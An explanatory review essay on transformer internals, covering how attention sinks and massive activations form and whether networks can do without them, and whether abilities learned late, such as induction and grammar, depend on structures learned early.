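McClendon and colleagues' measurements in Pythia suggest that Adam helps maintain the large coordinates. The raw gradient pushes the weights behind these coordinates outwards with a relative force of about 0.0001, far too weak to resist weight decay of 0.01. After Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, the push exceeds the decay. For randomly chosen coordinates, the push stays near zero.

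Adam can explain why the large activations are concentrated along a few coordinate axes, and chance can explain which axes those are, but neither explains why the first token's activations are so large.

### Why the activations are so large

Most current language models use pre-normalization, in which each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input but adds its output to the unnormalized stream, which can grow without limit. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues also normalized each block's output before adding it, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with sinks hardly changed, from 46% to 45%. When they replaced normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, the largest activation was only 153, but 61% of heads had sinks. Pre-normalization therefore accounts for much of the size of massive activations, and sinks can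 form without massive activations.

In the LLaMA3 8B ablation, removing the massive activations removed every sink because that network's heads had learned to recognize a sink by the constant vector that massive activations produce. Networks that never had such a vector learned to recognize the first token some other way. LLaMA3 8B therefore needs massive activations to produce its sinks, but networks in general can learn sinks without them. Massive activations can also occur in a network with few sinks. One of the models trained only on later positions had an activation of 42,365 and sinks in just 8% of its heads.

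Pre-normalization permits huge activations without explaining what makes them grow. Chen and colleagues look for the cause in the backward pass. If many later positions t attend to a sink, the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector in one head is

gradient at sink = sum over t of (attention from t to the sink) × (gradient at t's output).

If 2,000 later tokens each give the sink 60% of their attention, any part of the gradient that they all share is multiplied by 1,200. Parts that vary independently mostly cancel and grow only about 27-fold (0.6 × √2,000). In language models from several families, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token's input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. A large RMS shrinks this gradient before it returns to the residual stream, so the total gradient in the stream changed little from layer to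 layer, even where the gradient inside the attention block was very large.

On this account, massive activations should shrink if something else reduces the gradient. Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification that reduces the gradient on the path through the value vectors. It suppressed massive activations, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control that altered only the backward pass. The control makes this result some of the best evidence about how massive activations arise, because a purely forward explanation gives no reason for them to shrink.

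The account is still incomplete. The bound sets a minimum size for keeping the gradient below a given level but no maximum, so it can't explain why massive activations peak, whereas weight decay can. Chen and colleagues also describe massive activations as regulators that keep gradients stable, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and a smaller gradient is not the same as a lower loss. Their experiment shows that gradient pressure helps to make the activations large, but not that training favoured large activations because they relieve that pressure. If training didn't favour them for that reason, their extreme size is a by-product, even in networks such as LLaMA2 that fail without it.

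## Can networks be trained to do as well without attention sinks and massive activations?

LLaMA2 fails when researchers zero its massive activations, which shows that the trained network depends on them. A network that never had any might still predict text just as well. To find out, researchers have to keep massive activations from forming during training and compare the resulting network with an ordinary one.

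If a network trained without the part does as well as an ordinary one, the task can be done without the part, even though the ordinary network depends on it. If the new network does as well only when designers build in a substitute, the part's function is necessary, but something else can perform it. If performance falls and no substitute restores it, the part itself is necessary.

Variants of the toy model illustrate these cases. With the loss ½(a + b)², deleting a after ordinary training raised the loss to 3.125, but holding a and b at 0 from the start gives a loss of 0. If a instead has to supply a total of 5 by itself, the loss is ½(a − 5)², and holding a at 0 leaves it at 12.5. Adding a new number c that training can raise to 5 brings the loss back to 0. A fall in performance after removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the part is irreplaceable until someone has tried replacing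 it.

### Training without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The perplexities show what each change cost:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Normalize each block's output too | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
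| The same, but at the input normalize only queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Squash each coordinate instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate each head, using the current token | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Gate each head by a constant | 10.1 | 41% | 1,884 |
| Count the loss only after about 1,000 tokens | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The researchers report one figure per setting, so differences of 0.1 may be noise. Still, the largest activation can fall from 3,818 to 92 with no visible loss in performance. At this scale, predicting text does not seem to require massive activations.

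Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with V-scale, their method of reducing the gradient that flows back to sink tokens. V-scale multiplies each value vector v by

r / (r + C),

where r is the squared length of v and C is a positive number that training adjusts for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors. If r is a hundredth of C, the gradient passing back through the multiplication shrinks to between 1 and 3% of its size. If r is a hundred times C, the gradient changes by only about 1%.

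In a model with 0.3 billion weights, trained on 21 billion tokens, V-scale reduced the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the average for other early tokens from about 40 to 5.6. In a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 26 billion tokens, V-scale shrank the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. This model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the ordinary model, and its average accuracy on ten tests was 52.2%, compared with 51.6%. V-scale also improved retrieval of one item from among several in a long text, but results on a harder single-item test were mixed.

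V-scale also shrinks short value vectors in the forward pass, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the gradient. Chen and colleagues isolated that effect with a control that changed only the backward pass, but they ran it only in the smaller model.

Together, the experiment and the LLaMA3 8B ablation show that sinks and massive activations can depend on each other. Sinks help create massive activations during training, and the finished network may then need those activations to maintain its sinks.

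A change of optimizer can also prevent the outliers. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens in a run known as Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, and the usual outliers didn't appear. This shows that long training doesn't make outliers inevitable. Whether avoiding them makes the model perform worse depends on how it compares with a matched one trained with Adam.

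### Substitutes for the sink

Attention sinks are harder to do without than massive activations, because ordinary attention weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to add. Designers have tried several other ways to let a head add little.

Sun and colleagues gave each attention head an extra key and value that belong to no token and that training adjusts directly. GPT-2 models trained with these explicit attention biases formed no massive activations.

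OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use a simpler version, a learned sink term b in the denominator of the softmax function:

weight on j = exp(s(j)) / [exp(b) + sum of exp(s(k))].

With b = 10 and 1,000 tokens that each score 0, the tokens share about 4% of the attention weight and the other 96% goes to no token. This shrinks the head's output as much as a sink token with a zero value vector would. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations in gpt-oss.

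Similarly, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added register tokens to image transformers. These extra tokens correspond to no part of the image, and Darcet and colleagues proposed that they collect information about the image as a whole. Sun and colleagues found instead that registers, like massive activations, hold nearly the same values whatever the image. On that reading, a register is a built-in place for a constant that the network would otherwise store on an image patch.

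A gate is a more flexible substitute. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(w · h),

where h is the normalized residual stream at the current token, w is a learned vector, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If w · h is −3.2, the gate is 0.04, which shrinks the output as much as a sink that takes 96% of the attention. Their most effective version has a separate gate for every entry of the output.

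They compared gates in a model with 15 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| From the current token, between 0 and 1 | 5.76 | 4.8% | 94 |
| From the current token, between 0.5 and 1 | 5.90 | 45.1% | 892 |
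| Constant for every input | 5.92 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the value vectors | 5.82 | 29.7% | 125 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can get close to zero and its value depends on the current token. If the gate always stays above 0.5, it can't turn off a head's output, so the network still uses a sink. A constant gate can turn off a head only for all inputs at once.

The learned sink term in gpt-oss is also constant, but it can replace a sink because it competes with the tokens' scores. If the term is b = 10, a relevant verb that scores 14 still gets 98% of the weight. A constant gate of 0.04 would suppress the verb as strongly as everything else. A substitute for the sink therefore has to let a head output almost nothing on some inputs and still be active on others.

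Gating improved perplexity, but this doesn't show that sinks harmed the ordinary model, because the gate limited to values above 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still produced nearly half of the improvement. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra nonlinear step that a gate adds between two linear maps. The extra weights don't explain the improvement. Using the same number for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95, while one gate per head lowered it to 5.79 with under 1% as many extra weights.

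Networks trained on some tasks need neither sinks nor a substitute for them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two ways of training an eight-layer transformer to retrieve an answer. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the loss covered every position, but only 4.9% when it covered just the answer. Recall was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively. Heads trained only on the answer had to produce something useful at just one position, so training put less pressure on them to output almost nothing at the others. The experiment shows that this retrieval task doesn't require sinks, but a model trained only on answers hasn't learned to predict ordinary text.

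In the same experiment, with the loss on every position, attention to the first token was 46%, 9% and 41% for three seeds. A researcher who compared designs using only one seed could easily have mistaken chance for the effect of a design change.

If attention weights don't have to sum to one, sinks are no longer needed, which is why the sigmoid-attention models that Gu and colleagues trained had none. Such models can be unstable early in training because their outputs can be very large. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, for example, sigmoid attention gives each a weight of 0.5, for a total of 500 instead of 1. Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tested linear attention, which doesn't have the sum-to-one rule either, in a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.933, compared with 1.964 for ordinary attention. Linear attention differs in other ways too, so the lower loss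 doesn't show how much sinks hurt performance.

### When suppressing outliers does harm

In the same set of 2-billion-weight models, Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped the values in the residual stream throughout training. The largest activation in the ordinary model was about 6,000. With a cap of 1,000, the loss was 1.970 instead of 1.964, and it spiked often during training. With a cap of 100 or less, training broke down early.

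Networks seem to need large activations only when they have no gate. In models with gated attention, training finished even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Similarly, changing the feed-forward blocks to produce smaller activations raised the loss by 0.011 without gates but lowered it by 0.002 with them. Most of the harm therefore came from removing a function that the network had no other way to perform.

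Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that the function is rescaling. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 entries, each of size 1. Raising one entry to 64 raises the root mean square from 1 to 1.41, so normalization shrinks all the other entries to 0.71. A network can thus shrink most of a vector by enlarging one entry. In the models they examined, the learned scale factors for such entries were tiny, for example 0.006 where the average was 1, so the large entry contributed little after normalization.

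This would also explain why a few coordinates of gpt-oss's residual stream are still large at nearly every token, not just the first. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call these residual sinks. When they put a learned multiplier before each normalization in a model with gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. An entry of 6.4 with a multiplier of 10 has the same effect on normalization as an entry of 64, so the weights can supply the size instead of the residual stream.

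One result conflicts with the 7-billion-weight experiments. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced normalization with a squashing function, perplexity did not change, but when Qiu, Huang and colleagues did so, the loss rose by about 0.25 nats. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues used 0.0043 for their ordinary model, and their model with the squashing function trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 as their standard rate. If normalization mainly allows a network to be trained with large steps, removing it would do little harm in a comparison that uses small ones. Neither group tested this explanation across both set-ups.

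Other evidence suggests that sinks help. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens tended to score higher when more of their heads had sinks. Models with a sink forced onto the first token outscored models with gated attention on most tests. With five times as much training data, the advantage of gating shrank, while that of the forced sink remained.

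Sinks and better scores may be correlated because better training produces both. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8 and the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 19%. Doubling the training text improved perplexity to 9.5 and raised the share to 63%. The forced sink is stronger evidence because it changes the sink directly, but it is compatible with the view that a network needs some way to silence its heads and benefits from getting one early.

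*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary, with evidence from tasks in which the right behaviour depends on a trigger. Such a proof wouldn't show that other forms of attention need sinks, or that predicting ordinary text always requires them.

### Prevention and later removal

Preventing massive activations during training can be harmless because the other weights develop without them. Removing them from the trained LLaMA2 is disastrous because its attention heads already rely on the huge first-token vector, and no weights have adapted to its absence.

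Preventing attention sinks and massive activations from forming can do harm, as the failed runs with capped activations show. Prevention works when the rest of the design gives the network another way to perform the same function. Removing a massive activation and then retraining doesn't always produce a network that can do without it, either. McClendon and colleagues removed one, and it grew back once training resumed because the design hadn't changed.

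Removing sinks from a trained network does less damage in some kinds of model, such as masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that when Rulli and colleagues masked these models' main sinks, performance dropped only slightly. The sinks shift or vanish between rounds, which may keep other weights from relying on any one of them. These models can also gather information from both earlier and later words, so they may have other routes for it.

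A network that relies on sinks can also perform worse when another part of it changes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion weights to handle texts of 32,000 tokens, one with gates and one without. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 79.8% and the ordinary model 79.5%. The researchers then altered the position signal, without retraining, to extend the models' range to 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model's score fell to 72.9% and the ordinary model's to 37.9%. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the new position signal, while gates don't depend on it as much. They offer no theory of exactly how this happens, and adding gates changed other things besides the sinks.

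### How large the tests have been

Gated attention has the best evidence at scale. Besides the 15-billion-weight comparison, Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-weight models on 3.5 trillion tokens, shrinking the feed-forward blocks of the gated model to keep the number of weights equal. The gated model had a perplexity of 6.13, compared with 6.18 for the ungated model, and scored 59.6% rather than 59.1% on a broad test of knowledge. It was still ahead after this long run, but the perplexity gap of 0.05 was smaller than the 0.09 they found after 400 billion tokens.

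Alibaba used gated attention in a released model, Qwen3-Next. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it had weaker sinks than the other models they examined and a largest activation of only 38.5, whereas an ordinary Qwen model with 235 billion weights has activations above 1,000. Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss show that developers can build useful large models without massive activations. But neither is compared here with a published model that differs only in its attention, so these examples don't establish whether the substitute makes models of that size better or worse.

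For the other methods, most of the controlled evidence comes from smaller models or shorter training. The comparisons by Sun, Canziani and colleagues go up to 7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and those for V-scale go up to 1 billion weights and 26 billion tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report support for their rescaling account in models with up to 24 billion weights and on up to 1 trillion tokens, but they ran the comparisons described above with 2 billion weights and 120 billion tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to a set of components, but each of these components is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. A change that prevents sinks in one architecture may therefore fail in another, where sinks can form in a different way.

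## Do abilities learned late depend on structures learned early?

Attention sinks form early in training, but networks that never develop them can learn about as well if they have another way to turn off an attention head. Later abilities therefore do not necessarily depend on a structure just because it formed first. To show that a late ability depends on an early structure, researchers have to prevent the structure from forming, or supply it ready-made, and see how the ability is affected.

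### How one term makes the next findable

In some mathematical examples the dependence is easy to prove. Let each input be a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each of them +1 or −1 at random, and compare two targets that a network might have to learn:

staircase target = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

lone product = x₁x₂x₃.

The product by itself is hard to find because its factors are informative only when all of them are known. Even if x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the product is +1 only half the time, since x₃ is random. The staircase target contains the same product, but its first term depends on x₁ alone, and each later term is the previous term times one new input. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this the staircase property.

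A single unit is enough to show why it helps. Let the unit's output be the product of (1 + wᵢxᵢ) over all inputs, and suppose that training raises the average of output times target, a measure of how well the two agree. Any product of different inputs averages to zero, so almost everything cancels. What remains is w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₂w₃ for the staircase target and w₁w₂w₃ for the lone product. Each weight grows at a rate equal to its slope:

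| Weight | Slope, staircase | With all weights at 0.01 | Slope, lone product | With all weights at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 + w₂ + w₂w₃ | 1.01 | w₂w₃ | 0.0001 |
| w₂ | w₁ + w₁w₃ | 0.0101 | w₁w₃ | 0.0001 |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | 0.0001 | w₁w₂ | 0.0001 |

At the start, the slope for w₃ is equally tiny for both targets. But with the staircase, w₁ grows immediately. By the time w₁ reaches 1, the slope for w₂ is at least 100 times its initial value, and as w₂ grows, the slope for w₃ steepens too. All three weights reach 1 within about 1.5 time units. With the lone product, the weights grow together according to dw/dt = w², and reaching 1 takes 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 time units. In practice the lone product is even harder to learn, because training estimates slopes from limited data. With 10,000 examples, chance alone produces errors of about 0.01, a hundred times the initial slope.

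The weights learned first can also be the ones the finished network depends on most. With all three weights at 1, the unit's agreement with the staircase target is 3. Setting w₃ to zero reduces it to 2, setting w₂ to zero reduces it to 1, and setting w₁ to zero reduces it to 0. This happens only because the unit uses w₁ in every term. A larger network could compute x₁x₂x₃ in a separate unit. It would then have needed the first term to learn the product, but not to compute it after training.

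### Learning in stages

A network's loss often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly and levels off again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes many such loss curves to saddles. A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss decreases in some directions, like x = y = 0 in the earlier example ½(1 − xy)².

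Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network with one neuron has reached its lowest possible loss, a wider network can compute the same function with weights at which the slope of the loss is zero. That point is usually a saddle, since the extra neurons could lower the loss if they computed something different. They also prove that neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical, which makes a wide network behave like a narrower one. Under the right conditions, training passes close to the best solution with one unit (a neuron, an attention head or an image filter), then the best with two, and so on, slowing down near each.

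The reason the units don't all develop at once depends on the network's design. In a linear network, each pattern in the data grows as e^(st), where s is the pattern's strength. If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.01, the weaker one has reached only 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, growth is closer to dv/dt = v², the equation for the lone product. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second is still at 0.0099 when the first reaches 1, after 99 time units. A small lead from the random starting weights therefore determines which head develops first.

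Zhang and colleagues checked the difference in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the starting values were closer together, but widening the linear network had little effect. Making all patterns equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network but only shortened those in the attention model. Their analysis of training covers two-layer networks, although some deeper ones behaved similarly in simulation. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in stages like these.

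Learning in stages is weak evidence that later abilities depend on earlier ones, because the order of learning can look the same with or without dependence. In the linear example, the weaker pattern grows at its own rate from the beginning, whether or not the stronger pattern exists, and comes second because it is slower. In the staircase, x₁x₂x₃ comes last because it provides little training signal until the other terms are in place.

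That limits what we can conclude from the simple-to-complex order that researchers observe in practical networks. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* reports that transformers trained on ordinary text sequentially learn interactions among several elements. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, by Fel, Béthune and colleagues, followed 10,000 features in an image classifier. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. By the end, the simple features included colours and lines, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs. Over training, the features that mattered most to the classifier's decisions also became readable at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling into a base that the network can build on. The comparison is plausible, but it is based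 on observing one network during training.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Induction heads are a better-tested case. After "the cat slept, and then the", an induction head raises the score of "cat", because "cat" followed "the" earlier in the text. It does so with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At the position of "cat", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "the".
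2. At the second "the", the induction head looks for a position that "the" preceded. It finds "cat" and copies it to the output.

Without the previous-token head, nothing in the residual stream at "cat" would mark it as the word after "the". The induction head could still match the second "the" with the first, but it would then copy "the" instead of "cat".

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with finding this circuit, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) with observing that it typically forms during a sudden drop in the loss. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) places the circuit's formation in a two-layer language model with 3 million weights in two stages of training, which ended at steps 9,000 and 17,500 of about 50,000. Such timing is consistent with the idea that the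 induction head can form only after the previous-token head, but also with the two heads happening to develop at the same time.

Singh and colleagues therefore intervened during training. Their two-layer transformers were given two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and had to predict its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. The networks soon learned to choose one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy, and accuracy stayed there for a long time. Then the loss fell abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

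### Supplying part of the circuit

Clamping a part means fixing its activations, from the start of training, at the values an ideal version would produce, while everything else learns as usual. In a single-number version of an example from Singh and colleagues' paper, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², so the three parts a, b and c must multiply to 1 to minimize it. Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). When all three parts are 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001, so they make almost no progress at first. Clamping b and c at 1 changes the rate to 1 − a, and a then rises without a plateau. A plateau that persists under clamping is therefore a sign that the remaining parts still depend on one another.

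Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with one active head in its second layer:

| Clamped | Still to be learned | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's attention and output | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
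| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The researchers conclude that three parts develop together: the previous-token head, matching the current token to an earlier position, and copying the information found there. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy, but in some cases it controlled the timing. Training on more kinds of characters slowed matching but not copying, while training with more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network's loss.

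This is good causal evidence that each part makes the others easier to learn. But it doesn't quite fit the idea that late abilities rest on an early base, because the dependence runs in both directions. A previous-token head does little for this task until an induction head uses its output, and the induction head can't find the right label without the previous-token head. The parts are more like the factors of the lone product than like successive stages. In ordinary text, knowing the previous word also helps a model complete common phrases, so a previous-token head could be useful earlier and for another reason.

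Even in the small networks, the first layer had an earlier use. Singh and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the output without disturbing the second layer. This raised the loss at early checkpoints, but at the end of training it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. By then the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second, so its heads had become necessary for a different role than the one in which they first lowered the loss.

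No particular induction head was essential. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and each could learn the task when it was the only one active, though more slowly than all eight together. Removing the strongest head from the trained network reduced accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. The heads may have helped one another to form, though. The second head to emerge in the full network was among the slowest when trained alone, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the first head could have sped it up.

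The networks were tiny and the task was artificial. Clamping also supplies a perfect component, which ordinary training might only approximate. To get evidence about language, researchers have to manipulate a structure in a model that learns from real text.

### Grammar and syntactic attention

Naomi Saphra came to suggest that BERT's grammatical attention heads might be obsolete leftovers by asking what kind of evidence could show otherwise. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she sorts evidence by whether it comes from finished models or from their development, and by whether researchers observe a single case, compare natural variation across many cases, or intervene.

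Her title refers to an African bird whose eggs have individual markings. Most evidence now suggests that the markings, which European naturalists first assumed were camouflage, help the bird spot eggs laid by a parasitic finch. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment in which the birds spread to islands without such parasites and their eggs lost the markings over generations.

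Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study on which Saphra worked, filled in most of the grid for BERT:

| Evidence | Finished models | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has grammatical heads and handles grammar well | Syntactic attention jumps near step 20,000, and grammatical ability follows |
| Correlational | No significant correlation across 25 models | None given |
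| Causal | Removing grammatical heads does more damage than removing other heads | Suppressing syntactic attention during training leaves grammar worse |

Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention by counting how often the best attention head for each grammatical relation picked out a word's true grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability with 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

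Across 25 fully trained versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, scores for syntactic attention showed no significant relation to scores for grammatical ability. The attention heads may still matter, because all 25 models had formed the structure, and the differences between them may have been too small to affect grammar. Later results fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, grammatical ability began to improve rapidly before the attention score had finished rising. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of the structure and gains nothing from more.

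The evidence was clearer during training. In three new runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly around step 20,000, and the loss began a steep fall that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Accuracy on the sentence pairs jumped just after syntactic attention peaked. As with induction heads, this order suggests that the later ability depends on the earlier structure but doesn't establish it.

The researchers then changed the quantity that training reduces:

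training loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

For each related pair, the added term uses the largest attention weight that any head in the network gives it. A positive λ penalizes such attention and a negative λ rewards it. These were the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Accuracy on sentence pairs | Score on general language tests |
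|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Continuously suppressing syntactic attention prevented both its jump and the later jump in grammatical ability. Promoting it made both jumps happen earlier. These results are much stronger evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention than the damage caused by removing attention heads.

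The suppressed models still chose the right sentence 67% of the time, which supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The researchers acknowledge that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some grammar, and that the penalty might act on something closely associated with syntactic attention. For example, grammatically related words are often next to each other, and the suppressed models relied less on nearby words in general.

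The penalty also applied until the end of training, so the results don't show whether the model needed syntactic attention to learn grammar or to use it. Removing the structure only after the model had learned grammar, and then continuing training, would help distinguish the two.

### When an early delay helps

The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that an early structure is valuable because it is early. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps lowered the loss at step 100,000 from 1.77 to 1.75. The difference was statistically significant, but not after longer training. The structure also formed sooner and more strongly in these runs than in ordinary ones.

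Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between two strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. The models seemed to be learning to use words from a wider stretch of text instead of the nearest ones. Ordinary models may fail to learn that strategy because syntactic attention is simpler to learn and already lowers the loss. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention would let them partly learn the other strategy before syntactic attention takes over.

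When the researchers lifted the penalty well before step 6,000, the models recovered and did well. When they lifted it after the models had learned the alternative strategy, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does, and the models ended up somewhat worse. Lifting it while the models were learning that strategy gave the worst results on every measure.

Grammatical ability appeared after syntactic attention even when the experimenters shifted the timing of syntactic attention. So the ability seems to depend on syntactic attention forming first, but not on it forming early in training. An early structure can also keep a different one from forming, as happened to syntactic attention after the experimenters suppressed it for a long time.

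It is unclear whether this amounts to a critical period, a stretch of development during which experience has lasting effects that later experience can't undo or replace. Chen and colleagues suggest in their introduction that the alternative strategy closes such a period, but in an appendix they reject the term because models acquire syntactic attention as soon as the penalty is gone. That reason fits the runs with brief suppression, but not those in which the jump never came.

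### Traces of a forgotten language

In earlier work on critical periods in neural networks, Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred or upside-down pictures, then switched to normal ones. Starting on blurred pictures did lasting harm to the classifiers, but starting on upside-down ones did not. Blurring changes the fine detail that a network's first layers process, whereas flipping preserves it. This suggests that early layers are harder to revise than later ones.

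In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of a neural network after its training data changed. They modeled the experiment on people adopted from abroad as small children, who often lose their first language completely. Korean-born adoptees who had grown up in Sweden and the Netherlands could still relearn Korean sound distinctions unusually fast. Researchers often attribute this to a biological window in childhood, which neural networks don't have.

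The researchers trained speech recognition networks with 109 million weights on one language for up to 8,400 steps, then switched them abruptly to another. They used about 1,000 hours of speech in each of English, French and German. Twelve encoder layers turned the sound into an internal representation, and six decoder layers turned that into text. After a warm-up, they kept the learning rate constant so that a shrinking step size couldn't freeze the early weights.

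Accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9% within 4,000 steps of switching training from German to French. The decoder scored 25.4% when it received shuffled input instead of real audio, so after the switch it was doing little more than guessing from the preceding text. In French the network eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network that had learned only French.

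The German score came from attaching the original German decoder to the changed encoder, so a score at chance shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output. The encoder still held some information about German speech sounds, since a simple classifier could identify them from its early layers better than from those of a French-only network. The network also still organized German recordings slightly more like a German network, but only in layers 1 to 4. This remaining similarity was about 8% on a scale where 0% is the similarity between networks trained on different languages and 100% is the similarity between networks trained on the same language.

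Part of that trace came from exposure to any related language. Networks that had gone from English to French showed a trace of about 6% when tested on German, and their error range overlaps with that of the networks that had started with German. Retraining the networks on German better separated this general effect from the effect of having learned German first. Networks that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only networks and 12.8% fewer than networks that had started with English.

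To find the source of this advantage, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the networks that had started with German and the French-only ones. They gave each combination 2,000 steps to adjust to its new layers and then trained it on German. Swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced the advantage the most. They say in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but elsewhere they say that the swap removed a significant fraction of it, which is the safer claim.

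### Does dependence hold early structures in place?

Plantinga and colleagues attribute the traces to entrenchment, in which an early structure resists change because later structures depend on it. Changing how the first layers process sound would disturb everything computed from them, whereas few parts depend on the last layers.

The toy model shows how this could work. Let a be an early part that starts at 1, and suppose that new data would be best served by a = 0. If nothing else depends on a, the loss is ½a², and gradient descent covers half the distance in 0.69 time units. Now add nine later parts, each of which has already adjusted to a and starts at −1:

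loss = ½a² + ½(a + b₁)² + … + ½(a + b₉)².

Any movement of *a* towards 0 causes errors in all nine sums, and together these errors push it back. It can therefore move only as fast as the later parts readjust, and now takes about 6.6 time units to cover half the distance. In the earlier example, the nine later parts pushed *a* downwards because they had not yet adjusted to it, but once they have adjusted, they hold it in place.

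Here dependence slows a change without preventing it. The traces of German, by contrast, faded for about 15,000 steps after the switch and then levelled off, as one would expect if the remaining German-like features worked well enough for French. Gradient descent would then have left them unchanged, whether or not later layers depended on them.

The effect of longer exposure is also hard to explain by simple entrenchment. If a structure became more fixed as the network built more on top of it, more training in the first language should have left a larger trace. But on average, the trace was largest after 5,000 to 6,700 steps and slightly smaller after 8,400. Only networks switched from English to French showed a steady increase.

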